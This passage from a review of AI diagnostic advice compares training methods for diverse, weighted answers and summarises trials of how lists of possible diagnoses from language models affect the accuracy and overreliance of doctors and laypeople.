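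The variety in this study is across different people's situations, so it falls outside the three losses. A model could match its approach perfectly to every situation and still give each person only one view of the problem.

### Which loss each method treats

| Method | Diversity across samples | Alternatives within an answer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Not treated | Not treated | Better, for one answer |
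| Multi-Answer RL | Better | Better | Better on DDXPlus, poor on HotpotQA |
| Soft Preference Learning | Better | Not treated | Better for token probabilities only |
| DivPO | Better | Not treated | Not treated, and may make unequal answers equally common |
| MoDA | Better when the prompt gives a role | Only if someone merges the roles | Not treated |
| Evidence-seeking RL | Not tested | Gives a ranked list | None stated |
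| Two-stage advice training | Varies the approach between situations | Not treated | Not treated |

Three of these methods change preference tuning or add diversity to its reward, and mainly increase variety across samples. That helps a novelist who wants 40 ideas, or a developer who can sample many times and combine the results. Multi-Answer RL is the most promising for a patient who asks once, because it puts the alternatives and their weights in the same response.

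Its reward would need to change to suit diagnosis. Developers could score the list against the patient's confirmed disease instead of a reference differential, so that a plausible condition missing from the reference list counts as an error only for patients who don't have it. They would also need to let the list's length vary. The averaged penalty in Multi-Answer RL would then encourage padding the list, while the ranking reward of Hua and colleagues favors a single answer.

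A simple alternative would be to award one point if the list contains the true disease and subtract a small amount for every condition on it. With a deduction of 0.1, listing a condition raises the expected score only if its probability is above 10%. The invented patient's full list would score 0.7 on average, compared with 0.6 without embolism and 0.4 for pneumonia alone. Developers could set a lower deduction for conditions that are dangerous to miss, and score the weights separately with a Brier penalty that counts every unlisted condition as zero. They could also run preference tuning before or after this stage and compare the two orders to see whether it removes alternatives that a model has learned to list.

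## What lists of alternatives do to the people who receive them

Training or prompting can get a model to list tuberculosis alongside pneumonia, but the list may not help its reader make a better decision. Several experiments have tested whether it does, mostly on doctors. In the largest direct comparison, a list led to no better decisions than a single answer.

### A list against a single answer

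In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

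| Format of the advice | Average length | GPT-4's first or only diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when GPT-4's was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Reasoned diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

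Only the reasoned diagnosis clearly helped, and its result was 9.7 points better than the list's. The list may have had some benefit, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points worse than no AI to 9 points better.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors spot where the model went wrong, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. This explanation fits the checklist trial by Kämmer and colleagues, in which an incomplete list of conditions made students more confident but no more accurate. It doesn't explain why the radiologists favored the first item. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first on seven of the 20 lists, and the right one was second on three of those seven.

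The figures for wrong advice come from only seven cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for the reasoned one. The cases also weren't all the same, so the lists may have contained more tempting mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how often radiologists without AI would have made the same mistakes.

The formats also differed in how good the advice was. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 13 when it wrote a list. That difference of 15 percentage points is larger than the gap between the two groups of radiologists, so the list may have done worse mainly because its first item was wrong more often.

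Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from the effect of its quality in two ways, with conflicting results. In one analysis, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in these cases was 95.8% with a list, 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy that high means GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The result is reassuring about lists that start with the right answer but doesn't show what happens when a list starts with a wrong one.

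The other analysis kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still had about 2.8 times the odds of a correct diagnosis as those who saw the list. However, by default the paper counts a list as right if any of its five items is right. By that standard, the lists and the reasoned diagnoses were equally accurate (80%), so the adjustment may not have accounted for the difference in how often their first choices were right.

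After further adjustment for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the list group was 4.8 points below the group without AI. This is weak evidence that lists do harm, because listing five alternatives makes the advice longer, and adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect that the trial set out to measure.

The trial ran in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that lists may be more suitable when models are more accurate. The newest models probably make fewer mistakes on cases like these, though doctors might also check the models' answers less.

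### How much of the error comes from the list

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often doctors would have made the same mistakes as an AI model even without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed a list of possible diagnoses that changed during the conversation. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctors couldn't see.

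When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Much of the apparent overreliance was therefore doctors independently making the same mistake as the assistant. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but a real effect of that size would matter.

The assistant also helped doctors, who could submit up to three diagnoses. One of them was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The first diagnosis was right 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, which was not a significant difference. The doctors without the assistant had no reference tools, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary practice. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

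### Better lists and similar first choices

The most favorable evidence for lists comes from Google. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model they had optimized for diagnosis, on 302 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a differential without help. One then revised theirs with search engines and medical references, while the other could use those tools and also ask AMIE questions.

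| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search tools | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE and search tools | 25.2% | 51.8% |

AMIE improved the lists. It led clinicians to add the right diagnosis in 73 cases and to drop it in 11, while search tools led them to add it in 37 and drop it in 12. These counts imply that the AMIE group's initial lists included the right diagnosis less often (about 31% against 36%), so the final figures understate AMIE's advantage. Revising took about seven minutes in both groups. Independent specialists also judged the AMIE group's lists more comprehensive and more appropriate.

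Clinicians using AMIE listed the right diagnosis more often than those using search tools, but they put it first barely more often, because most of the extra right answers were further down the list. When the right diagnosis was on the list, it was in first place 49% of the time with AMIE and 55% of the time with search tools. The clinicians using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone, even though they could see images and tables that AMIE had no access to.

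This is partly because finding possible diagnoses and choosing among them are different skills, as the students who practiced reflection also showed. A list also can't supply missing evidence. Half of patients like the invented one have pneumonia, so a doctor who always diagnoses pneumonia is right half the time, and even a perfect list doesn't change that. The list helps by leading the doctor to order the sputum test and the blood test, whose results distinguish patients with different diseases. A trial that stops at the first diagnosis can't detect this benefit. McDuff and colleagues didn't measure whether clinicians would have ordered better tests or treated patients better, so their results don't show whether the longer lists were useful.

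Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, counted how often readers left out a right diagnosis that a chatbot had suggested. Six radiology residents read 40 difficult brain scans, using internet search for half and a GPT-4 chatbot for the other half, and named up to three diagnoses for each. They included the right one 61.4% of the time with the chatbot and 46.5% with search. The chatbot mentioned an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case. It mentioned the right one in 73 cases, but the resident left it out in 13 of them. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, call this an omission error, and call accepting a wrong suggestion a commission error. A longer list may be more likely to include the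 right diagnosis, but it may also make that diagnosis easier for the reader to overlook.

### Who benefits from a list

People who know less have more to gain from seeing alternatives they wouldn't have thought of. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested this with 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, from doctors just past residency to consultant hematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

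The list raised the scores of the newly qualified doctors and of attending physicians from other specialties. After they saw it, their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the hematologists, which were high from the start and didn't improve significantly. With seven physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small remaining difference.

When the right disease was missing from the list, physicians were far more likely to keep the same score or do worse. The odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,000. The measure combines getting worse with staying the same, and a list without the right answer gives a doctor little reason to improve, so the result doesn't quite show that such "biased" outputs can mislead doctors, as Yu and colleagues conclude. It does show that the benefit depends on whether the model found the disease.

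Revealing the model's reasoning didn't significantly improve scores or repair the effect of a bad list. This seems to conflict with the radiologists' result, but the radiologists saw the reasoning before answering, and without a list. The physicians in Chengdu had already answered twice, so reasoning that supported a list they had used may have come too late to change their minds.

A good model can also improve a beginner's first choice. In the trial in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with access to a language model gave the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model chose correctly and none of the others did. The trial compared having a model with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a list or a single answer helped more.

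Participants did badly in the largest study of laypeople. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used their usual sources, mostly internet search.

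When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. Part of the gap arose because participants often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The rest arose because many participants who had seen a relevant condition didn't include it in their answers.

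The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were on a list of relevant conditions that four doctors had compiled. Participants ended up naming 1.3 on average, of which 38.7% were on the doctors' list. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. Bean and colleagues didn't vary how many conditions the chatbots named, so we can't tell whether the lists caused this or whether single answers would have done just as badly. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that a patient who sees the right diagnosis among several will recognize it.

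### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that decision-support systems stop recommending answers. He called this approach "evaluative AI"; it is also known as hypothesis-driven decision support. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied the idea to images of possible skin cancers, and *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) ranks the hypotheses by the arguments that support and attack them.

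To put a number on the evidence, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used its weight:

$$\text{weight of } x \text{ for } h = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here $x$ is a finding and $h$ a hypothesis. The weight is positive if the finding supports the hypothesis and negative if it counts against it. A negative blood test like the invented patient's occurs in 5% of patients with an embolism and 30% of those with pneumonia or tuberculosis, so its weight for embolism is log(0.05/0.30), or about −1.8. Its weight for pneumonia is about +0.4, because the alternatives to pneumonia include embolism, which makes a negative result less common among them. A doctor who saw both numbers would know that the result is mainly evidence against a clot and only weak evidence for pneumonia.

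Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 laypeople, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against each price level, also without a prediction.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier penalty |
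|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence only, for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

Giving people evidence about every option made them much less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, but it also made them reject somewhat more of its correct predictions. Their probability estimates were slightly more accurate, and they took no longer.

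The test favored this approach, though, because the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If people behaved the same way with a better model, a plain recommendation would produce fewer total mistakes of these two kinds once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Evidence can also mislead people without any recommendation. For one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in a smaller follow-up group chose medium.

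*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. The study asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants who could click to see the evidence had an average Brier penalty of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only the model's probability, though these differences were not significant. The groups that received evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per person than those that didn't. Only 63% of the participants who had to click for the evidence opened all of it.

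These tasks resemble financial judgments more than medical ones, and neither study used experts. Kornowicz's question also had only two possible answers, so the evidence couldn't remind people of alternatives they had forgotten. The studies support showing short evidence upfront, since many people won't ask for it, but they don't justify leaving out the recommendation. Patients need a recommendation even more, given how poorly Bean's participants sorted the suggestions themselves.

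### How to present the alternatives

Readers seem to give a lot of weight to the first item on a list, so when two candidates are close, an adviser should state how close they are and what would reverse their order. For the invented patient, the odds of pneumonia against tuberculosis are 5 to 3. If a cough lasting more than three weeks were three times as common in tuberculosis as in pneumonia, learning that the patient had one would change the odds to 5 to 9. An answer that mentions the cough lets the reader correct the first choice.

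Having doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the list might also help, as the clinicians did in the AMIE and Chengdu studies. Le and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overreliance but can also make experts ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses. The best timing is still unclear.

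None of these medical trials tested the effect of adding probabilities to a list separately. The radiologists' lists were ranked but had no numbers, so a list with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would have looked the same as one with 95%, 4% and 1%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that no single way of using an unweighted set of answers is best, whereas a decision-maker can combine calibrated probabilities directly with the consequences of each action. This is the main argument for including weights, which the standard for an advisory answer requires.

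Without stated weights, people look for other signs of certainty, such as confident wording or repetition. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five participants used interfaces that could show ten responses to the same question, and some took agreement as a sign of accuracy. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also said repeated answers made them more confident. This is risky if preference tuning has collapsed a model's responses onto one answer. If pneumonia has a 50% probability but appears in 99.6% of responses, a careful patient who asks ten times will probably see it ten times and feel sure of it.

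The evidence on giving reasons is mixed, but it favors reasons that a reader can check. A justification that only supports its own diagnosis makes every item on the list look plausible. It is more useful to name the finding that best separates the top candidates and the one that fits the first choice worst. In the radiology trial, the list of five had room for only about 40 words per diagnosis, while the reasoned answer used nearly 190 on one. A compromise would be to explain the leading candidate fully and give each serious rival a sentence on why it is still possible.

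*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on list length. The researchers assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: identifying an object that flashed on the screen, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some participants had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which is longer when the model's uncertainty is higher. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

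People with lists of varying length were more accurate than people with three-item lists on all three tasks. The benefit was greatest when the model's confidence was high enough for the list to contain only one answer. When the researchers lengthened the lists for the emotion task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, although a difference that small could be chance. The participants weren't experts, and nobody's health depended on the result, but the same principle applies to advice, where a fixed number of alternatives hides the difference between a clear case and a doubtful one.

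The radiology trial also suggests that five diagnoses are often too many. The right one was first or second on 16 of the 20 lists and missing from the other four, so the third, fourth and fifth items were never correct. They could still have included something dangerous enough to check for, which is a better reason to add a diagnosis than reaching a fixed number. A rule of always naming three would keep embolism on the invented patient's list after the negative blood test, or replace it with something even less likely.
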